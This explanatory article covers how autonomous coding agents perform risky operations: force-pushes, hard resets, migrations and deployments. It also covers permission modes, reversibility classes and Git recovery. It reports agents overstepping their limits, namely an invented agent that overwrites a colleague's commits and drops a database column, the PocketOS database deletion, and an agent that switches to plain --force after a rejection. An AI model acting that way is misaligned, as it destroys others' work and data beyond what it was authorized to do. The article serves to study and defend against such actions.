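# Force-pushes, hard resets, schema migrations and deployments by autonomous coding agents

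## Coding agents and the systems they change

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used agents in late 2026. Most of what these agents do, such as reading files, changing a few lines and running tests, is easy to reverse. A few commands are riskier because they can overwrite a team's shared code history, discard unsaved work, change the structure of a database, or replace the software customers are using. Developers ran such commands by hand long before agents existed, sometimes with bad results. Many now let an agent run them under a blanket approval, a setting or instruction that allows the agent to act without asking each time.

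Suppose a developer has spent a week working on a branch, a separate line of development within a project, to build a new checkout page for an online shop. On Friday afternoon the developer starts an agent with its permission prompts turned off, types "get this branch shipped" and leaves the desk.

The agent first tries to update the branch with the main version of the code. Git, the program that keeps the project's history, blocks the update because one of the files contains a half-finished edit. The agent runs a hard reset, which discards the edit. The update then succeeds but rewrites the branch's history, so the server that holds the team's shared copy rejects the result. The agent then force-pushes the branch. The server accepts it, and the branch's history loses two fixes that a colleague added that morning. The new page also needs a different layout in the customer database. The agent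 finds a schema migration in the project, a script that removes an old column, and runs it against whatever database the configuration file names. Then it runs the deployment script, and the page goes live.

The example is invented, but each of its four commands is a common fix for the problem just before it, and a developer in a hurry might have typed the same ones. The developer asked for the branch to ship, which usually ends in a deployment, but it is harder to say whether the request also covered a colleague's fixes.

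### How a proposal becomes a command

The model in a coding agent produces only text, so it cannot run commands itself. To request a command, it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool, such as the shell (the program that runs typed commands), and gives the exact command. The surrounding software recognises the tool call and then runs the command, shows it to the user and waits, or refuses it. The software adds the resulting output, error or refusal to the conversation as text and calls the model again with the longer conversation. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

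When a proposed action is refused, the model gets the refusal as input and can propose something else, so the task can continue. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that Codex went on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of the refusals it received.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the fixed order in which the checks run in the mode where most Claude Code sessions now start. The software first looks for a rule, written by the user or the user's company, that allows the command, forbids it or forces a prompt. Next, it allows anything that only reads, along with edits to files in the project folder, except in a few sensitive places such as Git's own records. Nearly everything else goes to a permission classifier, a second model that decides before each action whether the agent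 may take it. All four risky commands in the example would go to the classifier unless a rule already covered them.

Commands that a coding agent runs normally run under the developer's account. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes an agent that drives a browser through the user's logged-in sessions and connects to outside services under the user's identity. Likewise, if the developer's laptop holds a key for the team's Git server, a saved login for a cloud provider and a database password in a settings file, a shell command that the agent starts can usually use all of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode allows the agent by default to read the `.env` file, where projects often keep passwords, and to send a credential to the service it belongs to.

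The server treats a force-push by the agent as a force-push by the developer because the agent uses the developer's valid key. The agent's blast radius, the set of systems, data and people that an action can affect if it goes wrong, is as wide as the developer's access unless someone has narrowed it. Some setups narrow it. For example, Codex's cloud version runs in a separate container on OpenAI's machines. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it makes configured secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

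### Git in plain words

Git stores a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the project's files, with an author, a message and a link to the previous commit. A branch is a name that points to one commit, and Git moves the name forward when the developer adds another. Many of the problems described later arise because a hard reset or a force-push can move the name to a different commit, leaving commits that can no longer be reached from any name.

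The developer and the agent edit files in the working directory, an ordinary folder. To record changes in the history, the developer adds the ones that belong together to the staging area, which holds changes for the next commit, and then commits them. Uncommitted work means changes in either place that are not yet part of any commit. A hard reset moves the branch to a chosen commit and discards uncommitted changes to tracked files, which are files Git already follows. The agent in the example used the command only for its second effect, to get a clean folder.

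Every developer on a team has a local copy of the project with its history. The team also keeps a shared copy on a server, often at a hosting company such as GitHub, which Git calls a remote. A push sends new commits to the remote and moves the remote's branch to match the local one. Normally, the push goes through only if the new commits build on those already there, so the branch loses no commits. A force-push removes that condition and makes the remote branch point to the new commit even if commits already there disappear from its history. The hard reset destroyed one person's unfinished edit, whereas the force-push changed a branch that the colleague also relied on, when the colleague was not there to object.

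### Databases, and where software runs

A typical database keeps its records in tables. Its schema defines which tables exist, which columns each one has, and what sort of value each column may hold. A schema migration is a scripted change to that structure, such as adding or dropping a column. Code and schema have to agree, since a page that looks up a delivery date will fail if the database has no column for one. Migrations therefore often accompany new code, and an agent told to ship a branch will tend to find one in the project folder.

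Git stores the migration script but not the customers' records, so going back to last week's commit restores last week's script without undoing the migration's changes to the database.

Teams usually run the same software in several environments. Development is the programmer's own machine, with sample data that can be lost without harm. Staging is a test copy, as close to the live system as the team can practically make it. Production is the live system, with real users and their data. Deploying means putting a new version of the software into one of these environments, and the deployments discussed here go to production.

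An agent may have little information about which of the three it is touching. The migration command can be identical in all of them, with only the address and password it reads from the configuration differing. A push can also trigger a deployment, because many teams automatically publish whatever arrives on a particular branch. Claude Code's classifier relies partly on names. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a push to a side branch called `production`, `release` or `gh-pages` may count as a production deployment, and any host with "prod" in its name counts as a sensitive target by default. Those are sensible guesses, but they don't help with a live database whose name is uninformative. The guide says companies can also list their sensitive systems explicitly.

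### How much an agent may do without asking

Both vendors let the user choose how often the agent stops for approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Plan mode normally limits it to research and a written proposal until the user approves the plan. `acceptEdits` lets it edit and delete files in the project folder without asking. In auto mode, the classifier reviews actions instead of the user. `dontAsk`, meant for unattended jobs, refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user. `bypassPermissions` runs commands immediately, and Anthropic tells users to keep it for isolated environments, such as a container without internet access.

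Codex has two settings for controlling the agent, which teaching slides from UT Austin summarize as what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The first is the sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent's commands. According to OpenAI, commands in the sandbox can by default write to the current workspace but can't access the network, and the project's `.git` folder, where Git keeps its history, is read-only. The second setting, the approval policy, determines what happens when an action would go beyond that boundary.

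This arrangement catches the Git commands in the example without having to recognise them. A hard reset must write to the `.git` folder and a force-push to a hosting company's server needs the network, and the boundary restricts both. An agent can still delete a file in the workspace without crossing the boundary.

OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, describes three modes for handling an agent's requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Under "Ask for approval", the user decides. Under Auto-review, a second agent decides, but the sandbox limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Full access removes the boundary, so the agent doesn't need to ask. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of named permission profiles, then in beta, that offers similar sandbox levels, from read-only to unrestricted.

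| Setting | What runs without review | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | The user decides |
| Claude Code, `acceptEdits` | Also edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user decides |
| Claude Code, auto | Reading, and most edits in the project folder | A classifier decides |
| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | Deny rules and a few fixed safeguards remain |
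| Codex, Ask for approval | Reading, editing and routine commands inside the sandbox | The user decides |
| Codex, Auto-review | The same | A reviewer agent decides |
| Codex, Full access | Everything, with network access | No boundary remains |

"Blanket approval" can therefore mean different things. A Codex user can set the approval policy to `never` and keep the sandbox, so the agent works without asking for approval but stays within the sandbox's limits. Or the user can start Codex with a flag nicknamed `--yolo`, which removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox, giving the agent access to the rest of the machine.

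In the online shop example, Manual mode would have shown the developer each of the four commands before it ran. Auto mode should have blocked them, because Anthropic says its classifier blocks force-pushes, hard resets, and production deployments and migrations by default. A vague request does not lift the block. According to Anthropic's guide, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. With both the prompts and the classifier's checks turned off, all four commands would have run without interruption.

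A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Vendors have spent much of 2026 trying to offer an option between bypassing permissions and constant interruption. OpenAI released Auto-review in April because, according to Trębacz and colleagues, users had until then chosen between frequent approvals and Full Access. In August, Anthropic began to make auto mode the default. That same month, OpenAI retired a stricter Codex policy called `untrusted`, which had prompted before every command that changed anything. Its replacement prompts only when the agent tries to go beyond the sandbox, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026).

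When there are fewer confirmation prompts, each remaining one matters more. A confirmation is a pause in which a person must approve one specific action before it runs. Even `bypassPermissions` keeps one for an `rm` command that would delete the user's home directory. In the terminal, the command is refused if no one answers the prompt within two minutes. Users can turn this prompt off with a variable named `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. OpenAI's Codex release notes for early November, as collected in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), also mention command rules that require fresh human approval.

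The products already require a second confirmation for some actions, but they let the user decide much of the list. One can argue that an agent should confirm nothing after blanket approval, because the developer turned the prompts off on purpose and is entitled to make that choice, and repeated prompts prevent the agent from working unattended. The argument for still confirming some actions is that the developer gave approval before it was clear that the task would affect a colleague's commits and a column of customer data.

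## When an operation can be undone

How much the timing of the developer's approval matters depends partly on whether anyone can restore the colleague's commits and the customer data afterwards. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *POLAR* that researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that existed before it.

That definition is too broad for a coding agent. Someone could retype a half-finished edit that a hard reset discarded, but perhaps nobody remembers what it contained. In other cases, only the hosting company may be able to run the steps that restore the earlier state. And restoring every file does little good if a stranger has already copied a password from one of them.

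Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration that deal with these gaps:

- Someone recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history that the actor can reach or in a copy made before the action ran.
- The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

All of these conditions must hold. For example, a server's audit log may contain every old setting, but the agent may have no way to reapply them. "The actor" is whoever's access is being assessed. For a coding agent, this is usually the developer whose keys it uses.

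### What reversibility does not measure

Whether an operation can be undone is a separate question from how much harm it does, though the two are easy to confuse. Deleting a scratch file that has no copy is irreversible but harmless. A faulty deployment to an online shop may be easy to roll back, but doing so doesn't recover the sales lost in the meantime.

Whether an operation can be undone is also separate from whether it was authorized. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that the prompt did not authorize, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads something sensitive. The definition does not depend on whether the action can be undone. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to tidy up a five-file folder and the agent deletes everything, including `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials.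 A backup would have made the deletion reversible but still unauthorized. A user who types "drop the old orders table" has authorized a deletion that may be permanent.

Reversibility also does not depend on how likely the agent is to make a mistake. Waghmare and Sufi classify each call on the assumption that it succeeds as requested. A better model will drop the wrong table less often, but a dropped table will be just as hard to recover.

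### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested default policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the action changes no outside state | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The actor writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user approved earlier |
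| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask for each action |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or makes up for the effect, as with disclosure or destruction without a copy | Never act autonomously |

Under the R4 policy, a person can still explicitly authorize the action. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested is a little simpler than the table. It requests authorization for any call classed R2 or higher and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the agent software's own rules. A call's worst effect determines its class, and a call that the software doesn't recognize counts as R4.

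The line between R1 and R2 separates restoring a state from compensating for a change. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which proposes its own classes for agent actions, traces the idea of compensation to the saga pattern, a 1987 database technique in which each step of a long job has a compensating step to run if the job fails. A refund compensates for a payment, but the account history then shows two transactions instead of none. Kang and colleagues quantify this difference with a recoverability score from 0 to 1. Their system deducts for losses such as a cancellation fee and gives a sequence of actions the score of its least recoverable step. They note that the score doesn't measure overall safety or whether the user authorized the action.

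In the checkout example, the hard reset is R4 because no copy of the half-finished edit exists. The force-push is probably R3 because the colleague likely still has the two fixes on their laptop but has to push them again. Dropping the column is R4 if there is no backup, and R3 if there is a backup that only a database administrator can restore. The deployment is harder to classify because the team can usually put the old version back, but customers may already have placed orders through the new page.

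### Recording the prior state

A full record is hard to keep because agents change much more than source code. They install packages, fill databases, edit configuration and start services. *Returning to Development States* (2026) compares what different kinds of saved copy preserve. A Git diff covers only files under version control, a filesystem checkpoint covers files on disk, and a full sandbox snapshot preserves the running machine.

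Current products record less than that. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, but according to Anthropic it tracks only the edits Claude makes with its file-editing tools. It misses changes made by shell commands and most edits by subagents, the helper agents Claude can start. It also keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them after about 30 days. A hard reset is a shell command, so rewinding to a checkpoint would normally not restore an edit the developer had typed by hand.

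Some research systems try to make the effects of shell commands reversible. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose undo log misses side effects, such as a package installation that rewrites a project file. The agent therefore also keeps a hidden second Git repository and takes a snapshot at every step that modifies files. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) takes a snapshot before any command it considers uncertain, restores it if the command fails, and discards it if the command exits cleanly. This works for a crashed installation but not for a text replacement that runs without errors on the wrong files, because the system then deletes the snapshot the user needs.

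Git's own records need protection too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can delete or overwrite the `.git` folder. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a rewind tool that does not touch the workspace's top-level `.git` folder, so a rewind restores the files but does not undo the agent's commits, resets or history rewrites.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases where they could determine recoverability, 40% were unrecoverable, 31% were easy to repair and 29% took substantial effort. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a quick fix, so these figures probably overstate how often losses are permanent. The researchers propose a filesystem called YoloFS, which holds back all of an agent's file changes until the user accepts them. The agent can return to earlier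 snapshots but can't accept or discard the session's changes itself. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's review.

All these tools act on the machine the agent works on. A rewind cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service, as *AgentRewind* acknowledges. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, found that 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and that rollback of external effects such as payments or deletions was even rarer.

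Waghmare and Sufi's scheme lets a team lower an action to R1 only after its software has made and confirmed a copy. In their file tests, when the copy was unavailable, the action went back to R4 and the edit did not run.

### When an undo fails or destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common undo procedures do what people expect. They ran six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program, through 16 scenarios, with two sets of test data for each scenario. For Git, they compared the branch, staging area, files and any merge in progress before and after each undo, and for SQLite, the database's structure and rows.

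Waghmare and Sufi found that after an ordinary commit, a soft reset, which moves the branch back but leaves the files and staging area alone, restored everything they measured. It failed to do so when the commit completed a merge, the operation that joins two branches. While a merge is pending, Git keeps a few marker files that record which commit it is joining and the merge message. The soft reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files but not the markers. A developer would see the right files, but the next commit would be an ordinary one with no link to the other branch. Waghmare and Sufi had provisionally rated the commit tool R1, and they concluded that the rating needs a condition.

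A partly staged file caused a less noticeable loss. Developers sometimes stage one version of a file and then keep editing, so the staging area and the working directory hold different versions. When the agent's reset cleared the staging area and the undo procedure added the file back, Git staged the newer version. The working file survived, but the undo procedure did not restore the version staged for the next commit.

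The most troubling result involved a table that the agent had created. If another person adds a row to it and someone then undoes the agent's work by dropping the table, that row is lost too. The database then matches its starting state exactly, so a before-and-after comparison would show a perfect recovery.

Returning to the starting state can destroy work, because that state contains nothing that people did after the agent acted. A team usually wants the state it would have had if the agent had done nothing and everyone else had carried on. In a Git scenario, the undo failed in a different way. A contributor committed after the agent did, and the undo command, which went back one commit, removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

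Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to undo an agent's change to a text file that was edited again afterward. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edit in all eight cases. Restoring it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit protected the later edit every time, but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one. It removed the agent's change and kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs, and it stopped without changing anything when they were on the same line.

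The database tests gave a similar result. SQLite had already committed the agent's update by the time the tool returned, so a later rollback command could not undo it. When the old values had been saved, a reverse update could restore the row if nobody had changed it since the agent's update. If someone had, the reverse update left the newer value in place.

These tests were small and artificial, and the writers took turns, so they show that an undo can fail but not how often. Waghmare and Sufi did not test simultaneous edits, which would presumably be harder. The results also suggest that delay matters. If the agent acts on Friday afternoon and the developer notices on Monday, restoring even an intact backup could erase a weekend of customer orders.

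### Backups, secrets and administrators

A backup cannot serve as a record of the earlier state if the same operation deletes it, as happened at PocketOS in April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that an agent running in the code editor Cursor hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment. To fix the problem, the agent deleted a storage volume, which removed the production database and the backups attached to the volume in about nine seconds.

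Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Such a backup meets the recording condition for a bad migration or a corrupted table, but not for wiping the volume, which destroys both the data and the copy. Whether a backup meets the condition therefore depends on the action to be undone.

PocketOS got its data back. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" offsite, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on Railway's blog. Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with the founder of PocketOS. Early contacts with Railway had suggested that the data was gone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In hindsight the deletion was R3, but anyone classifying it beforehand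 with only the customer's information should have called it R4.

Whether a deletion could be undone also depended on how the agent made it. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the API the agent used deleted the volume immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume through the same API that April, that the deletion was permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, so the same request is now much easier to undo.

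An agent that pushes a secret can't undo the exposure by removing it. Suppose the agent commits a database password to a public repository, notices, and rewrites the branch without it. The agent could restore the old state because it was on record, but someone may have read the password in between. A leaked credential "cannot be unread", as Zhong and colleagues put it, and Soldani likewise lists pushed commits among the things that a local rewind can't un-send. Waghmare and Sufi classify intentional delivery of content to outsiders as R4 even when the sender can delete the stored message, and a backup can't lower that class under their scheme.

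The team can still limit the damage by disabling the password. Datta (2026) warns in *Railway's security incident* that customers of the database service Prisma Postgres have to replace the credential completely, because creating a new connection string does not disable the old one. This stops future use of the old password but can't take back any customer records that someone copied in the meantime. If the password was pushed to a private repository and everyone with access was already entitled to it, arguably no outsider has seen it, but the agent would need to know who has access before relying on that.

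Sometimes the record exists and no outsider has seen the change, but only an administrator can restore the earlier state. The Railway customer docrocket-mad accidentally dropped a schema from a production database and, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked the company to check for a disaster backup that the customer could not access. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, this is R3 at best because the outcome depends on another person. An administrator with access to the backup might rate the same command lower.

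Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 is a mixed category. It includes both changes that a help desk reverses in ten minutes and changes that take weeks of negotiation to reverse, which arguably belong in separate classes. Still, asking beforehand seems a reasonable default, because an agent working at night can't tell whether anyone will answer.

### Using the classes to decide when to ask

Sorting actions by reversibility might reduce the number of approval prompts, since the agent could go ahead with anything restorable. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public test suites. They replayed each action through their gate and counted how often it would have triggered an approval prompt. The runs covered office and customer-service tasks, not coding, and all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

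The number of prompts did not fall. On the 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have issued 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. One likely reason is that few real tools qualify as restorable. Of the 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled, 333 had no effect and only 31 were R1, so most tools that change anything fall into a class where the gate issues a prompt.

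The gate did better on runs with instructions planted by an attacker. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. Their gate would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for the read/write rule. All 11 extra cases came from treating web page retrieval as a possible leak. When they counted it as ordinary reading, the gate's total fell to 18. A rule that prompted only for high-severity actions produced far fewer prompts on harmless runs (1,087), but caught only nine of the attacks.

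Kang and colleagues tried a stricter policy, in which the gate refuses any change without a good enough recovery path. They tested six models on customer-service tasks in three domains (airline, retail and telecom), and average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Stronger models often did worse with the gate. For example, gpt-oss-120B's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores don't measure prevented harm, so some refusals may have been worthwhile. But customers often ask for changes that are hard to reverse, and an agent that refuses all of them can't do its job.

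Any such gate also depends on correct labels, and the evidence for Waghmare and Sufi's labels is weak. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, and 75 of his ratings matched the draft labels. Even this agreement is not independent, because he is a co-author and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. He rated 67 tools higher than the draft and only six lower. The disagreements were partly about whether outsiders might observe a change and who can reverse it, the same questions that make the secret and administrator cases difficult. They were most common for R1, where the default policy lets the agent act first and notify the user afterwards. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools with that draft label to a higher class.

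## Force-pushes and protected branches

In the checkout example, the agent removed the colleague's two fixes from the branch by forcing a push that Git had just rejected to protect commits like those. But Git also rejects harmless pushes for the same reason, and a developer or an agent who works with branches every day soon gets used to overriding these rejections.

### What a push changes

Uploading commits destroys nothing, so a push can lose work only when it changes where a remote branch points. According to Git's manual, an ordinary push may move an existing branch only if the new commit's history includes the branch's current commit. Git calls this kind of update a fast-forward.

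Git makes this check on the pusher's side, before it tries to update the branch. The `--force` option turns the check off, and so does a plus sign before the branch name, as in `git push origin +checkout`, which is easy to miss. The `--force` option applies to every branch in the push. If Git is configured to push all branches whose names match branches on the server, one forced push can return a branch the agent never worked on to an old state. The server can still reject a forced push under its own rules.

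Deleting a remote branch doesn't require a force flag. The command `git push origin :checkout`, with nothing before the colon, deletes the branch `checkout` from the remote unless the server forbids it.

Reverting is much safer than rewriting history. `git revert` adds a new commit that undoes an earlier one. The earlier commit stays in the history, so an ordinary push can publish the result. The blog post *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* recommends reverting commits that others may already have, rewriting only commits that never left the machine, and, when unsure, assuming that others have them. This rule suits agents well because an agent often can't tell who has pulled a branch. The post also warns that after someone reverts a merge, merging the same branch again does not bring the reverted changes back, because Git counts those commits as already merged. The developer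 has to revert the revert first.

### Why agents force pushes

Git identifies each commit by a hash calculated from the commit's contents and its link to the previous commit, so changing a commit means replacing it with a new one that has a different hash. Amending replaces the latest commit, for instance to correct its message. Rebasing copies a series of commits onto a new starting point, usually the latest version of the main branch. If the original commits are already on the remote branch, Git rejects the push because the new history doesn't contain them, even when nobody else uses the branch.

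Users often ask agents to rewrite Git history. Willison, in *Using Git with coding agents*, recommends having agents undo commits, combine them and reword their messages, and considers agents very good at it. He overstates how recoverable mistakes are when he writes that "everything in git can always be undone". This is mostly true of committed work on one's own machine, but on a shared branch, somebody has to notice that a commit is missing before anyone can restore it.

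When Git refuses a push, it prints a hint to run `git pull` first, as in the example in *Git* (2023), an extract from the book *Boost Your Git DX*. After a rebase, pulling would normally merge the old commits with their new copies. This loses nothing, but the history then contains the same changes twice, which defeats the purpose of tidying it. Forcing the push is therefore often right on a branch that only the agent uses. However, the same command also works when a colleague has added commits to the branch, and it can remove them.

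### One rebase and a colleague's commit

Suppose the checkout branch started from commit A on the main branch, and the developer has pushed commits B and C to it. The main branch has since gained commit M. The agent rebases the checkout branch, which creates copies of B and C, B′ and C′, on top of M. Meanwhile, the colleague pushes commit D to the checkout branch.

```
On the remote:          A---B---C---D
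On the agent's machine: A---M---B′---C′
```

Suppose an agent rewrites a pushed commit C as C′ after someone else has pushed D on top of C. An ordinary push fails because C′ does not have D among its ancestors. It would fail even without D, because C′ doesn't build on C either. The agent therefore can't tell from the refusal alone whether a force-push would remove someone else's work from the branch.

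With `--force`, the remote branch moves to C′. The rebased copies preserve the developer's changes, but nothing on the branch now contains the colleague's.

Force-with-lease is a force-push that succeeds only if the remote branch still points to the commit last recorded in the pusher's copy of the repository. Git keeps that record in a remote-tracking branch, here `origin/checkout`, and updates it whenever someone runs `git fetch`. This command downloads new commits without changing the local branch or files. If the agent's machine last fetched before the colleague pushed, the record points to C while the remote is at D, so Git rejects the push and the colleague's work is safe.

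If a code editor fetches in the background before the agent pushes, the record moves to D and matches the remote, although the agent's branch still doesn't contain D. The lease check then passes, and the push removes D from the remote branch. Git's manual warns that the protection is "trivially defeated" when a background process refreshes the record automatically.

`--force-if-includes` adds a check on the local branch. Git keeps a local record, called the reflog, of the commits the branch has pointed to. It searches the reflog for an entry whose history contains the commit in the remote-tracking branch. In this example, no entry's history contains D, so Git rejects the push again. Once the agent merges D or rebases its commits onto D, the push can go through.

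| Push | What Git compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Is D an ancestor of C′? No | Refused |
| `--force` | Nothing | D drops out |
| `--force-with-lease`, no fetch since C | Record at C, remote at D | Refused |
| `--force-with-lease`, after a background fetch | Record at D, remote at D | D drops out |
| The same, plus `--force-if-includes` | Has the local branch ever contained D? No | Refused |

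The agent itself, not just an editor, may run the fetch while working out what is going on, as a developer pointed out on the blog of the software company Karakun in August 2026. When the developer tested this, a force-with-lease push went through and discarded two commits. In the opening example, the colleague pushed the fixes in the morning and the agent updated the branch in the afternoon. If the agent ran a plain `git fetch` to get the latest main branch, it probably also refreshed the record for the checkout branch, and force-with-lease alone would not have saved the fixes.

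`--force-if-includes` has no effect without `--force-with-lease`, or when the lease names the exact commit it expects, as in `--force-with-lease=checkout:C`, where C stands for the commit's hash. That explicit form doesn't need the extra check because it ignores the local record. It would reject the push here, with or without a fetch, because the remote is at D. Few people type the hash, but an agent could easily note it before starting a rebase. A team that prefers `--force-if-includes` can set `push.useForceIfIncludes` to `true`, which adds the check wherever it applies.

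Even with the options combined, a push can still discard D, because the reflog includes earlier states of the branch. If the agent once had D on its branch and then dropped it with a reset, the check passes whether or not the agent dropped it on purpose.

A bigger weakness is that the agent chooses which push options to use. In another session, the Karakun developer's agent, Claude Code, amended a commit and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`. Git rejected the push because the local record of the remote branch was out of date. The agent immediately tried again with plain `--force`, without fetching or looking at the remote. The push replaced only the agent's own earlier commit, so it did no harm, but the agent hadn't checked that beforehand.

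### Rules on the server

A protected branch is one on which the hosting server refuses certain changes. Because the server enforces the rule, it applies regardless of which options the agent adds or whether the push comes from a script.

On GitHub, an administrator can write a branch protection rule for a single branch or for all branches whose names match a pattern. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, each rule blocks force-pushes and deletion by default. A rule can also require changes to go through a pull request (a proposal to merge one branch into another) and require a set number of people with write access to approve it. Protecting branches in a private repository requires a paid plan.

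GitHub also offers rulesets, which do much the same job as branch protection rules. Only one branch protection rule applies to a branch at a time, but several rulesets can apply together, and the strictest version of each rule applies, according to GitHub's *About rulesets*. Anyone who can read the repository can see its active rulesets, so an agent could check them before pushing. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists blocking force-pushes and restricting deletions among the rules on by default.

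GitLab, another hosting company, protects a project's default branch automatically. According to GitLab's *Protected branches*, when several rules match a branch, the most permissive one applies for most settings. Adding a strict rule to a lax one may therefore change nothing on GitLab, although it would tighten a GitHub ruleset. GitLab also advises teams that want every change reviewed to set direct pushing explicitly to "No one" instead of leaving the field empty, because anyone who can push directly can bypass merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) and their approval rules.

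None of these defaults would have helped the colleague in the example, whose fixes were on a side branch. GitHub protects a branch only once someone has written a rule that matches it, and GitLab automatically protects only the default branch. A team could block force-pushes on every branch, but then developers couldn't update their own pushed branches after a rebase. Many teams would find that too strict, so on side branches they rely on the lease options and on recovering lost commits.

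### When the agent inherits a bypass

By default, a GitHub branch protection rule does not apply to the repository's administrators or to anyone with a custom role that permits bypassing it. Administrators can remove this exemption by turning on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". GitHub's rulesets, by contrast, apply to administrators unless the ruleset lists them as allowed to bypass it. According to GitLab's older documentation, administrators of an entire GitLab installation have needed explicit permission to push to a protected branch since version 16.0.

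An agent that pushes with an administrator's key also gets the administrator's exemption from branch protection. This matters most in small projects, where the developer who runs the agent often owns the repository. That developer may believe the main branch is safe when a force-push from the agent would succeed.

Protecting the main branch would also block the Karakun developer's own small direct pushes, and exempting the developer's account would exempt the agent too. Even without exemptions, the protection is incomplete, because GitHub administrators can edit or delete rulesets and, by default, GitLab project maintainers can unprotect a branch. An agent with access to a suitable token or logged-in session could do the same.

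The developer recommends a separate account or app for the agent, with no right to bypass the rules. This also keeps the agent's mistakes from appearing under the developer's name. But it complicates reviews, because GitHub can require approval from someone other than the last person to push. The developer's approval doesn't satisfy that rule if the agent pushes as the developer, but it may if the agent has its own account. One person could then start the agent and approve its work without a colleague looking at it.

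GitHub's own hosted agent, Copilot cloud agent, can push to only one branch, according to GitHub's *Application card*. If a user calls it from an existing pull request, it pushes to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, it pushes to a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`. It can't push directly to the default branch. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the agent's credentials allow only simple pushes, that the agent can't run `git push` itself, and that the person who asked it for a pull request can't approve that pull request.

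These limits mean the agent can do much less damage than a developer can, but an existing pull request may still contain several people's commits. An administrator can also loosen the limits. If a ruleset is incompatible with the agent, GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* suggests adding Copilot to its bypass list. The branch limit applies only to the hosted agent. Copilot's command-line version runs on the user's machine and relies on permission prompts, which the user can turn off.

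### Getting overwritten commits back

A force-push takes D off the branch without immediately erasing it, so the team's first task is to find a copy.

The colleague who wrote the overwritten commit, D, almost certainly has a copy of it. Evil Martians' *git push --force and how to deal with it* describes the best case, in which a teammate pulled the branch just before the mistaken force-push and can force-push the good version back. This works if the team acts at once. If people have already built on the new history, a second force-push discards their work, so it is safer to copy D on top of the current branch.

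The developer's machine may have a copy of D too. If a background fetch let the force-push pass the lease check, that fetch also downloaded D, and the developer can usually find it through the reflog. After a plain force-push with no earlier fetch, the machine never had a copy.

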